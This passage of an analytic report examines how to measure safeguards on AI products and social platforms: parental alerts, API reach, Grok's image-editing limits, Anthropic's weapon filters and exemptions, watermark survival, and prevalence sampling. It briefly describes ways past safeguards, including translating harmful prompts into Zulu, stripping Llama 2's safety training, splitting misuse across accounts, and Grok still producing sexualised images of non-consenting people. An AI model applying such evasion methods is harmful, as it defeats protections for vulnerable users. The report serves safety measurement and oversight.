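If a real alert does 20 times as much good as a false one does harm, OpenAI should send an alert whenever the probability of real danger is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Most alerts sent near that threshold would be false. OpenAI took a similar view when it launched the feature. It said it would sometimes raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but thought this was better than staying silent.

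The rule treats *B* and *C* as fixed, but false alerts would probably change both. Parents who have had several false alerts may ignore a real one, which reduces its benefit. A teenager whose parents confront her over a short story she was writing may stop confiding in anyone, or may move to a logged-out session, where no alert is possible. The institute saw a milder version of this problem in ChatGPT's referrals. Its experts judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD warranted a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one for 27 of them. A teenager who keeps seeing needless referrals may stop reading them.

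Human review reduces false alerts but takes time and staff. Suppose 2 million teenagers had linked accounts and 0.15% of them, or 3,000, were in a suicidal crisis in a given week. Software with a sensitivity of 88% and a false-positive rate of 1% would send reviewers about 22,600 conversations a week, about 2,600 of them from teenagers in crisis. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 1,900 hours, or 47 full-time staff, before allowing for night shifts and other languages. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest a company of OpenAI's size could meet the one-hour target as long as few families link their accounts. With ten times as many linked accounts, the company would need ten times as many reviewers or more precise software.

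Reviewers can also consider whether the parent is safe to tell, which the threshold rule leaves out. One of the institute's four invented teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old living with an abusive father, and in one test message the user wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The institute counted the lack of alerts on the test accounts as a failure. But a careful reviewer might have decided against alerting the father because of that danger, and OpenAI would have had no second parent to contact, since a teenager can link to only one.

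## Products, customers and copies that a safeguard does not reach

Age prediction and parental alerts are features of ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's models also run inside other companies' products, where a teenager has neither protection, however good the detectors are. The factor *s* accounts for this gap. It is the share of warranted moments that occur on a surface with the safeguard. Companies rarely publish it, and for some surfaces they couldn't, because they don't see what people do there.

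### How one model reaches people

Most developers offer a model through their own app or website and also sell access through a programming interface (API). Other firms use the API to put the model's replies in their own apps, customer-service systems and toys. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock resell the same kind of access. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy.

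A safeguard's coverage depends on where it is implemented. Refusals learned in training are part of the model's weights, so they are present wherever the model runs. A server filter covers only the traffic that passes through it, which can include the API and cloud platforms but never a downloaded copy. Account features, such as a link to a parent or a break reminder, apply in only one product.

Trained refusals reach more copies of a model than other safeguards do, but anyone who has a copy can remove them. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2, which Meta had released for download.

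Toys show what can go wrong with API access. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported on Kumma, a talking teddy bear that FoloToy had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The bear told testers where to find knives and matches, and it discussed sexual fetishes. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules. ChatGPT isn't meant for children under 13, but that limit applies only to the app, and OpenAI had to rely on FoloToy to protect the toy's users. OpenAI does offer developers a free moderation tool, but it is opt-in, and firms rather than parents decide whether to use it.

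The table sets out where three companies' published descriptions place some of their safeguards. "Not stated" doesn't mean that the safeguard is missing.

| Safeguard | Developer's own app | Developer's API | Other companies' clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: real-time misuse filters on its most capable models | Yes | Yes, apart from exemptions | Yes, apart from exemptions |
| Anthropic: 30-day storage of conversations with those models | Yes | Yes, apart from a temporary waiver | Yes, apart from a temporary waiver |
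| Anthropic: matching uploads against known child-abuse images | Yes | Probably ("first-party services") | Not stated |
| OpenAI: teen mode and parental alerts | Yes, in ChatGPT | No | No |
| xAI: block on editing photos of real people into revealing clothing | Yes for the Grok account on X; not stated for the separate Grok app | Not stated | Not stated |

The first two rows have a wider reach because Anthropic attached the rules to the model. Under its support page *Covered Models*, the same policies apply to the listed models in Anthropic's apps, on its API and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The third row is narrower. Anthropic's transparency page lists 12,614 matches with known child-abuse images in the first half of 2026, and 2,018 reports of new images that a classifier found. Those numbers cover Anthropic's first-party services, so they can't show how many such images people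 uploaded to Claude through another company's cloud.

### Grok's limits on editing photos of real people

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has its own app and website. People can also tag its account on the social network X, where it replies in public. At the start of 2026, X users asked it to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos*.

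On January 14, X announced that it had stopped "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported that the change applied to all X users, including paying subscribers. Creating or editing any image through the account also now required a paid subscription, according to TechSpot (2026). A further measure, covering both Grok and X, would stop users from creating images of people in bikinis or underwear, but only in countries where the law forbids it.

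The main block therefore applied only to the X version of Grok. The Washington Times (2026) described it that way and noted reports that it wasn't working yet. Bloomberg's headline left out that the block was limited to X, so a reader who saw only the headline would have thought that Grok could no longer make these images anywhere.

Nine reporters then tested it for Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*. They gave the chatbot clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and said that the person in the picture did not consent. In many attempts, they added that the person was vulnerable or that the images would humiliate them. Although Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images in the same numbers, the chatbot still produced them. It complied in 45 of 55 attempts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, a fall that could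 easily be due to chance. xAI didn't answer Reuters' detailed questions and sent its stock reply, "Legacy Media Lies".

The 82% figure is strong evidence that the protection on X did not extend to the chatbot, but it isn't the rate at which Grok complied with the public's requests, because the reporters chose their own prompts. *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that an overwhelming majority of the user-made Grok content a think tank examined in mid-January showed nudity or sexual activity. This also suggests a gap in protection, but it is harder to interpret because xAI had built a "spicy" mode for adult content and some of the images may have shown invented people. The analysis also doesn't show how many requests Grok refused, since it measured a share of the images that Grok made.

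A count from one surface can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose people make 1,000 abusive requests a day, 700 through the public account and 300 through the chatbot, and both comply every time. xAI then blocks all such requests on the account, and half of the people making them there move to the chatbot. The account's count falls by 100%, but the total number of abusive images falls by only 35%, from 1,000 to 650.

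The block on X probably still did more good than that 35% suggests, because the figure isn't weighted by severity. An image posted as a public reply to a woman's own post humiliates her in front of her followers, whereas one made in a private chat does the most harm if someone shares it.

X users later noticed a new setting in the upload menu that blocks Grok from modifying a photo. Neither X nor xAI had announced it, according to Engadget. The setting is opt-in, so people at risk have to find it, and it can only cover photos they post themselves. It presumably does not protect a copy that someone saves and uploads to Grok or a different image generator.

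### Anthropic's account of its stricter protections

Anthropic has published much more about the scope of its safeguards against weapons. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter standard for models that might help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could give such help, but couldn't rule it out. The main protection is a set of language models that check each request and reply in real time and block dangerous material.

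Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes several limits on what the filters cover. At first they dealt only with biological weapons, although the standard also concerns chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, didn't need them. Anthropic designed the filters to block help that someone would need over weeks or months, not single facts that anyone can look up. Some customers were exempt from the filters. The same filters ran on outside cloud platforms, but the later monitoring there had "some technical implementation differences".

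A companion document, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), adds that protection is weaker against plots that need only a little guidance or that use methods Anthropic hadn't concentrated on. It also describes the largest test of the approach, a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four managed all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. But the challenge used earlier filters, which were larger than the ones Anthropic deployed and covered a different kind of weapon. Although the result is encouraging about the method, it can't stand in for *t* on the biological filters that customers encountered.

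This is about as clear a statement of scope as any developer has made, and readers can tell from it which uses the filters don't cover. But Anthropic didn't say what share of traffic went to exempt customers or to models without the filters, so *s* remains unknown.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, but often too loosely to stop even the less skilled kind of attacker that the filters are meant to stop. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic did not receive the flags that would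 have exposed the problem.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message that people sent on those platforms in the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. That seems reasonable, though the search would have missed any misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to recognise.

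Anthropic's previous Risk Report, published in February while the filters were still off, hadn't treated these platforms as a source of risk. A company can honestly overstate a safeguard's scope because it lists only the surfaces it has thought of. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and said that other unknown gaps were now more likely. It found this gap because the transcripts still existed, but it doesn't have transcripts for all its traffic.

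### Exempt customers and deleted conversations

Some customers have good reasons to want a filter off. A vaccine laboratory, for example, asks many of the same questions as someone planning a poisoning. Anthropic concedes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its Fable model isn't yet usable for professional biology research, because it passes requests on subjects like virology and toxicology to another model, Opus 5. Anthropic plans to give trusted biologists fuller access.

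Under ASL-3, Anthropic manually vets the customers it exempts from the filters. It checks that the organisation is legitimate, has followed the usage rules and has sound information security. It continues to monitor exempt customers and can turn the filters back on. An exemption lowers *s*, but if the vetting works, few of these customers' requests are at-risk use, so the exemption removes far less protection than their share of traffic suggests. The danger is that someone steals an exempt customer's login. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked credentials, particularly from exempt organisations.

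Zero data retention contracts also limit protection. Under these contracts, the developer doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's replies after returning the replies, as Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains. Real-time filters still run, but the developer can't review those prompts and replies later.

Reviewing a user's past messages matters because a single request often gives too little evidence. Suppose a weak detector flags 1% of an ordinary user's messages and 5% of a misuser's. No company could ban people over one such flag. But if it stores 200 messages from each user and investigates anyone with eight or more flags, it will investigate about 79% of misusers and only 0.1% of ordinary users, assuming the flags are independent. If a misuser spreads the 200 messages evenly over five accounts that the company has not linked, the chance that any of the accounts reaches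 eight flags is below 1%.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* also argues that the most sophisticated misuse can run across many sessions and accounts, so a company has to keep data long enough to connect them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to keep conversations with its most capable models for at least 30 days. For these models, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* now override any earlier promise not to retain data. On Amazon's cloud, access depends on the setting that lets Amazon share data with the developer. In an example in AWS's *Data retention*, Fable 5 is unavailable to a customer who hasn't turned it on.

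Banks, hospitals and law firms objected because many of them work under rules about who may see their data. In autumn 2026 Anthropic began introducing a compromise that lets customers keep the stored conversations in their own cloud account. Automated systems search the conversations for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Until this arrangement is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no retention. OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement in August 2026, according to The Stack's *Anthropic’s new Mythos and Fable models*.

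Sending the flags to the customer may work better than review by Anthropic for a bank worried about stolen logins, because the bank knows what its employees normally do. It works less well if the customer is the one misusing the model. It's also unclear whether anyone would connect activity that an attacker had spread over several customers.

No-retention contracts also make coverage harder to measure. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for these customers, so it can count how often a filter fired. But it can't reread the conversations to check whether the filter was right or to find cases it missed. Developers therefore have to estimate the false-positive rate and sensitivity on this traffic from other sources, and they will be tempted to assume that both match the rates on stored traffic.

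### Countries and languages

A safeguard can be in every one of a company's products and still not reach users in much of the world. Crisis resources are the simplest example, because a helpline number works only in the places it serves. OpenAI said in 2025 that ChatGPT refers people in the United States to the 988 crisis line, people in the United Kingdom to Samaritans, and everyone else to findahelpline.com, an international directory. A user in Nairobi who is thinking of suicide therefore has to look up a helpline in the directory, a step that a user in New York doesn't have to take. Anthropic shows a banner on Claude.ai with local helplines from ThroughLine, a company whose directory covers more than 170 countries. The banner appears only in Anthropic's own app, so a firm that builds a wellbeing app on Claude has to provide one itself.

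Companies also introduce safeguards in some countries before others. OpenAI delayed age prediction in the European Union for some weeks because of regional requirements. X's block on images of people in underwear depended on local law, so the same request could fail in one country and succeed in another.

Language affects *t* more than *s*, since the filter is present but may not detect harmful text in every language. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach translated 520 harmful requests with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4. Fewer than 1% succeeded in English, compared with 53% in Zulu. Trying each request in several languages that are rare in training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, raised the success rate to 79%. That year, Yue Deng and colleagues found that users of such languages were about three times as likely as users of widely spoken ones to encounter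 harmful content, even when they weren't looking for it.

These results are old, and developers have since trained their models on harmful requests in more languages. Anthropic's recent system cards report very similar rates of harmless replies across several languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean. Those languages all have tens of millions of speakers and plenty of text online, so the comparison doesn't show whether the gap has closed for Zulu. Refusing a plainly harmful request is also easier than noticing despair, which people express through idiom and understatement that a translated test set won't contain.

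Suppose half of at-risk conversations are in English, and a detector catches 90% of those but only 60% of the rest. Its overall sensitivity is 75%, but a company that tested only in English would report 90%. For a misuse filter, the true figure is lower still, because an attacker can choose a language the filter handles poorly.

### An AI label's path from generator to viewer

A label that tells viewers an image came from AI depends on more handovers than most safeguards do. The generator must mark the image, the mark must survive editing and upload, the platform must read it and show a label, and the viewer must notice it. Different companies control these steps, and none of them sees the whole process.

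In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two images with each, including an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They searched the files, the documentation and any available code for marks that software could read. They found such marks in 19 products (38%), five of which marked only some of their images.

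| Where the product's model comes from | Products tested | Products that marked at least some images |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own model | 10 | 8 |
| Another developer's model, mostly through an API | 15 | 6 |
| Models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them | 10 | 2 |
| A model the company offers under its own brand without naming the source | 15 | 3 |

Stability AI and Black Forest Labs include watermarking in some of their models, but Rijsbosch and colleagues couldn't detect it in many of the products that use those models, as we would expect given API access. Only nine of the 50 products put a visible mark on the image, and in five of these the user could remove it by ticking a box or paying.

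The 38% is a share of products. ChatGPT and Gemini both mark their images and probably produce far more images than most of the phone apps in the sample, so the share of images with a mark could be well above 38%. The share could be well below 38% among images made to deceive, because a careful forger will pick a generator that doesn't mark its images.

Many marks are then lost when images are shared online. Of the 19 products, 12 recorded an image's origin in its metadata (descriptive text stored in the file), and six of those used no other mark. Social networks often strip metadata automatically to save space and protect privacy. Invisible watermarks, which alter the pixels slightly, are more likely to survive, but only eight products had them. A platform also needs the right detector to read one.

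Audits suggest that most of the remaining coverage is lost when content is posted to platforms. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, uploaded 516 AI-generated test posts to large social platforms in 2025 and found correct labels on about 30%. In a smaller test that October, *The Washington Post* uploaded a video from OpenAI's Sora, with its record of origin intact, to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was artificial, and only in the description, where few people would look.

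The 38% is a share of generators and the 30% is a share of posts, so multiplying them to get 11% does not give the share of AI images that viewers see with a label. If 60% of the AI images on a platform came from generators that mark them, and the platform labelled 30% of those and none of the others, 18% would have a label. The 60% is a guess, because nobody appears to have measured the real share.

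Low coverage may also cause some harm of its own. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people more willing to believe false headlines without warnings. Viewers who get used to AI labels could likewise mistake an unlabelled fake for a real photograph.

Google said in May 2025 that it had marked over 10 billion pieces of content with SynthID, its invisible watermark, and by November the total had passed 20 billion. These totals show that watermarking is practical at a very large scale, but they don't show what share of AI content is marked, because Google doesn't know how much everyone else has made. If the world had produced 20 billion pieces of AI content by May and 60 billion by November, the marked share would have fallen from about 50% to 33% while Google's total doubled. A running total can't fall, so it would look like progress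 even if most people had moved to generators that don't add watermarks.

The total also counts marks whether or not anyone checks for them. Since November 2025, people have been able to upload an image to the Gemini app and ask whether it contains SynthID. This helps viewers who are already suspicious but does little for someone scrolling past a convincing fake. A negative answer also doesn't prove that the image is real, since it may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID.

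New rules mostly address the first step. The marking duties in the EU's AI Act were due to apply from August 2026, though a later amendment gave products already on the market more time. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that these duties fall on the company that offers the finished product, not on the developer of the underlying model. Hundreds of small app makers therefore have to do what a few model developers could do once for everybody. Enforcement will also be hard, since only three of the 40 providers in the sample outside Hugging Face were based in the EU.

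California's AI Transparency Act, also scheduled to take effect in August 2026, deals with that problem through contracts. A large developer that licenses its generator must require the licensee to keep the marking in place, and must withdraw the licence if it learns that the licensee has removed the marking. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users the origin data they find. Until then, the law lets platforms decide whether to take this step, which had the worst results in the 2025 audits.

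## How to measure coverage and its effect on harm

No single method measures every step from a safeguard to its benefit. A company's records can show which accounts have a setting on, but not whether a 15-year-old is using an account registered to an adult. Outsiders can check who is using an account, but only for a few hundred people. The table lists what each method measures best, using the letters from the benefit formula.

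| Method | What it measures best |
|---|---|
| Company logs | *a*, among users the system recognises |
| Random samples of conversations | *t*, false positives, and the share of at-risk conversations with the safeguard on |
| Test accounts run by outsiders | Whether a surface has the safeguard (*s*), and whether it responds to particular scripts |
| User surveys | Awareness, reasons, and part of *e* |
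| Direct observation of people's devices | *d* and *a* |
| Experiments that withhold or delay a feature | The effect of the whole chain on harm |

### Company logs

Logs are the cheapest source of data and cover every account. One query can count the linked teenagers, the invitations parents sent and the links that lasted a year. But the company's mistakes about who its users are also appear in the logs, which contain only what the software was set up to record. When Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms, for example, the logging that would have revealed the problem was off too.

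A company also chooses which query results to publish, and an audit doesn't necessarily correct for that choice. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an outside auditor's opinion that the company's content-moderation figures for late 2021 were fairly stated under specified criteria. Such an audit can catch bad arithmetic and missing records, but the auditor would also approve an accurate retention rate for a tool that almost nobody uses.

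Meta accepted a much more intrusive arrangement in August 2026, when it settled with the states that had taken it to trial. It agreed to default time limits on teenagers' accounts and stricter age checks. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, according to Tech Policy Press' *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. The auditor reports to a committee of state attorneys general and the public gets summaries, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age-assurance architecture and gave Meta a release* reports that the settlement also sets numerical accuracy limits for the age checks. With the raw data, the auditor can run queries that Meta would rather not run, but outsiders will learn the results only if the summaries include them.

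### Random samples and prevalence

Logs don't record what a detector missed. Social media companies have had the same problem. Of the hate speech that Facebook removed in 2021, its software found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6% when the company began publishing the figure. Facebook (2021) conceded that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If the company removed 100 hateful posts and left 900 others up, the rate would still be 97% as long as its software found 97 of the 100 before users reported them.

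Facebook therefore relies more on prevalence, the share of all views that go to content breaking its rules. To estimate prevalence, a company draws a random sample of all views, whether or not its software flagged the content, and reviewers judge whether the content broke the rules. Facebook (2019) counts views instead of posts because content does harm when people see it, and a few posts get a very large share of the views.

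YouTube's version is the violative view rate, the estimated percentage of views that go to videos breaking its guidelines, excluding spam. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* argues that this rate is more informative than how quickly the company removes videos. A video that stays up for over a day but gets 100 views probably does less harm than one that reaches thousands of people within hours.

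Google commissioned the MIT statistician Arnold Barnett to review the method. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube samples thousands of views every day and has each video judged by trained reviewers. The estimated violative view rate for the first quarter of 2021 was 0.18%, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. Barnett called the approach statistically sound, but he didn't have the underlying data and didn't evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

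YouTube put the rate at 0.63 to 0.72% in late 2017, and Google (2022) reported 0.10 to 0.11% for July to September 2022, a fall of about 85%. The NZ Herald noted that YouTube would not disclose the total number of views of these videos. If people watched more YouTube in 2022 than in 2017, that total fell by less than the rate did. A company can also lower the rate by loosening its guidelines.

A chatbot company could use the same method on conversations. It would sample them at random from all its traffic, have trained readers mark the ones that needed a response, and then check, for each marked conversation, whether the safeguard was on and whether it acted. Coverage and sensitivity would come from the same set of cases, so the company would avoid multiplying percentages with different denominators.

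The difficulty is that at-risk conversations are rare. In an invented example, 15 in every 10,000 conversations need a response, so a random sample of 100,000 contains about 150. If the safeguard acted in 80% of these, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.064

or about 6 percentage points. With a sample of 4,000 conversations, which would be large for an opinion poll, the company would find about six cases and the margin would be over 30 points.

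Low coverage makes the estimate of *t* even less precise. The 6-point margin assumes that the safeguard was on in all 150 cases. If the safeguard were a parental alert that was on in only 5% of them, the company would have seven or eight cases from which to estimate *t*. It could still estimate coverage from the same sample, at 5% give or take about 3.5 points. A company with an opt-in alert can therefore use a random sample to learn that the alert is on in few at-risk conversations, long before it has enough cases to learn how well the alert works.

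### Sampling more heavily where risk is high

At five minutes each, reading 100,000 conversations would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for four people. A company can reduce this work by reading a larger share of the conversations that are likely to matter, then correcting its estimates for the uneven sampling.

YouTube's software gives videos risk scores, and YouTube divides views into four groups by score, plus a fifth for videos without one. Barnett illustrates the method with a hypothetical population in which 0.2% of views are of videos that break the rules. The lowest-risk group has 80% of the views but makes up about half of a daily sample of 4,000. The highest-risk group has 1% of the views and makes up 6.4% of the sample. The estimate of the rule-breaking share is right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about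 6,800 views to be as precise.

In the earlier invented example, 0.15% of conversations need a response and the detector catches 80% of these cases. Now suppose a risk score puts 2% of conversations into a high-risk group that contains 90% of the cases. The detector catches 85% of the cases in this group and 35% of the others. The company reads 8,000 conversations from the high-risk group and 32,000 from the rest. On average, it would find the following.

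| | High-risk group | All other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all conversations | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Conversations read | 8,000 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| Cases found | 540 | 4.9 | 544.9 |
| Cases the detector caught | 459 | 1.7 | 460.7 |
| Weight | 0.1 | 1.225 | |
| Cases after weighting | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Caught after weighting | 45.9 | 2.1 | 48 |

Each group's weight is its share of all conversations divided by its share of the sample. High-risk conversations are 2% of the traffic but 20% of the sample, so each counts as a tenth of a conversation. Without the weights, the detector's sensitivity would appear to be 85%. With them, it is 48 ÷ 60, or 80%, and the share of conversations needing a response is 60 ÷ 40,000, or 0.15%. Both weighted figures are correct, and the sensitivity's margin of error is again about 6 points, with 60% less reading.

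This sample contains about nine times as many cases as a simple random sample of the same size, yet the company still has to read 40% as many conversations to reach the same precision. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the roughly five cases in the lower-risk group, because each counts for twelve times as much as a high-risk case. Skipping that group would save 80% of the effort and lose very few cases, but the company would then report an inflated sensitivity of 85%, because it would leave out the conversations where its detector is weakest.

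*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily system of this kind at the image-sharing site Pinterest. Using risk scores raised the share of violating items in the sample by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. The scores come from the same models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules, but they only affect how likely an item is to enter the sample, not whether it counts as a violation. A poor score therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it, provided that every item has some chance of selection.

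Pinterest has a language model judge the items, which costs over 90% less than human review. Specialists label a separate test set, and people recheck a random part of each day's sample. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5 to 6.5% in the prevalence of content that violates a policy.

Errors by the labelling model matter more as cases get rarer. Suppose that a model recognises 90% of the conversations that need a response and wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest. With a true prevalence of 0.15%, it would report about 0.235%. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

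true prevalence = (measured prevalence − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Here *r* is the labeller's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. The correction recovers 0.15% in this case, but only if the company knows *f* precisely. If *f* could be between 0.05% and 0.15%, the true prevalence could be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.21%. It would probably be better to have people reread everything the model marks, since there is so little of it.

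Reading more conversations doesn't help when the readers disagree. Dobi and colleagues found that much of the day-to-day variation in many policy areas came from ambiguous cases and changes in topic, not sample size. Chatbot conversations are probably harder to judge than pictures, since the clinicians OpenAI hired agreed with each other only about three-quarters of the time.

### Privacy limits on reading conversations

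People usually expect a conversation with a chatbot to stay private, unlike the videos and pictures they publish. OpenAI's staff already read conversations that its software flags. To find the conversations that the software missed, someone also has to read unflagged ones, nearly all of which belong to people who were never in danger. In the simple random sample above, 99,850 of the 100,000 conversations needed no response.

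Having a model read the conversations first makes the process much less intrusive. Suppose a cautious labelling model catches 95% of cases and wrongly marks 1% of the rest. It would pass about 900 of the 40,000 conversations in the weighted sample to human readers. They would also need to check a random selection of the other 39,100 to estimate what the model missed, but names and places could be removed from these first. Some users will also object to a machine reading their conversations for this purpose, although the safeguard itself usually has to read them anyway.

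Staff can often learn how common a problem is without reading individual conversations. In 2024 Alex Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic described Clio, a system in which Claude summarises conversations and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, discards groups that come from too few people, and shows staff only descriptions and totals for the rest. A company could measure coverage by topic if it also recorded whether the safeguard was on and whether it acted in each conversation. The totals would still include the model's mistakes, so this method works better when people also read a small sample of conversations.

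A company can also use differential privacy, which means adding random noise to a count before publishing it so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is included. At a fairly strict setting, and if each person contributes at most one case, the noise typically changes a count by one or two. That hardly matters for a count of 150, but it makes a count of three nearly useless. Like discarding small groups, adding noise hides figures for small populations, such as 13-year-olds who write in a less common language, and these populations may also have the worst coverage. Combining several months of data is often the best solution.

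Asking for volunteers avoids most of the privacy problem but makes the sample less representative. A teenager who has been writing about self-harm is unlikely to donate her conversations to researchers, particularly if a parent has to agree. Customers with no-retention contracts are missing from the sample entirely. A company should therefore report what share of its traffic the sample could have come from.

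### Test accounts run by outsiders

Outsiders can test safeguards by opening their own accounts, though they can't draw a random sample of other people's conversations. They need no permission, and they know each test user's age and situation because they invented them. In spring 2026, for example, the German consumer federation vzbv used test accounts to assess how five social media platforms protect minors (*Protection of minors on social media platforms*, 2026).

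The best-known test of this kind came out in September 2025. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director, worked with academics from New York University and Northeastern University and with child-safety groups to test Instagram's tools for teenagers. They sent messages and comments between accounts they had created. According to WORLD's *Instagram unsafe for teens by design, report says*, they tested 47 of 53 tools. They left out two because testing them would have meant uploading harmful content, and four because they judged that those had more to do with privacy or choosing content than with safety.

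They found that 64% of the 47 tools were no longer available, didn't work or were very easy to get round. Eight tools (17%) worked as Meta described, and the rest helped but had notable limitations. The campaign group Fairplay concluded in its own announcement, *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children* (2025), that Meta had broken its safety promises. Reuters (2025) reported that researchers at Northeastern had corroborated the findings.

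Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative" and said it misrepresented the company's work on teenagers' safety, according to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. Meta also said teenagers with its automatic protections saw less sensitive content, got less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

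Both sides could be right, because Béjar's group counted tools and Meta described what happened to teenagers. One good default that keeps strangers from messaging teenagers could protect them more than thirty of the broken tools would have if they had worked, so the 64% isn't the share of protection that is missing. But Meta didn't publish the size of these improvements or say which teenagers it had compared, so its reply gives readers little reason to think the tools work. Unlike Meta's claim, many of the group's findings are easy for others to check by opening two accounts.

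In 2026 New York University's Cybersafety Research Center tested 86 child safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working* that to pass, a feature had to work as described and be one that children could realistically find and use. Only 35 passed, and the companies largely disputed the results. The second requirement is sensible for judging a product, but it makes the total harder to interpret, because a feature could fail by being broken or by being buried in a menu. Separate totals for the two requirements would be more useful, since a broken feature needs repairing and a hidden one needs a new default.

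One failure on a test account is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard always works. Test accounts are much weaker evidence of how often it works, because the testers choose the scripts and have few accounts. Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT's alerts have these limitations.

### Why surveys run above the logs

In the Ipsos survey, 29% of parents whose children used image-sharing apps said they used the parental controls on them, whereas Discord's and Snapchat's own counts suggest around 1 or 2%. The difference could mostly be due to honest mistakes, because when few people do something, even a modest share of mistaken answers can outnumber the true ones. Suppose that 2% of families have linked accounts and all of them say so. The survey will show 29% if about 28% of the other families also say yes. Families who forget that they have a link can't balance this out, since only 2% have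 one to forget.

Some parents answer yes in a survey because they are thinking of the phone's own controls or a rule at home. Others set up a link that their teenager has since removed, and some may want to sound like careful parents. The units also differ, since surveys count parents and the company's logs count accounts. A mother who supervises one of her son's three accounts is one yes out of one in a survey, but one out of three in the logs. Parents who agree to answer questions about online safety may also be more attentive than those who don't.

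Nobody seems to have published a comparison of parents' survey answers with their own account records. A company could easily do this by surveying a random sample of parents and, with their permission, checking their accounts. It would then know how often parents who use a safeguard, and parents who don't, say that they use it. It could use those rates to correct other surveys, with the same formula that corrects for a labelling model's errors.

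Questions about what people would do are even less reliable. In a survey by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by car insurers, over 60% of drivers said they would be open to leaving an audible speeding alert turned on. When the institute checked cars that had the alert, only 14% had it turned on. The survey and the check covered different drivers, and some owners may have been willing to use the alert but never found the setting. Either way, the survey would have been a poor forecast of *a*.

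Surveys are still the best way to learn what people know about a safeguard and why they turn it off. They can also measure part of *e* that no log contains, such as whether a parent talked to the teenager after an alert.

### Checking settings directly

The IIHS inspected cars directly to find out how many had the alert on. In *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) sent trained observers to ten dealerships around Washington, DC, from August to October 2023. When a customer brought in a car for service, an observer opened the settings and noted which safety systems were on. The data therefore didn't depend on drivers' memories or reports, or on figures from carmakers.

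The observers mainly studied lane-departure systems, which warn a driver who is drifting out of the lane or steer the car back. They checked 2,384 vehicles from six makers. They counted only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car, because a system that turns itself back on wouldn't show what the driver had chosen. They also left out cars driven fewer than 100 miles, because their owners had had little time to choose.

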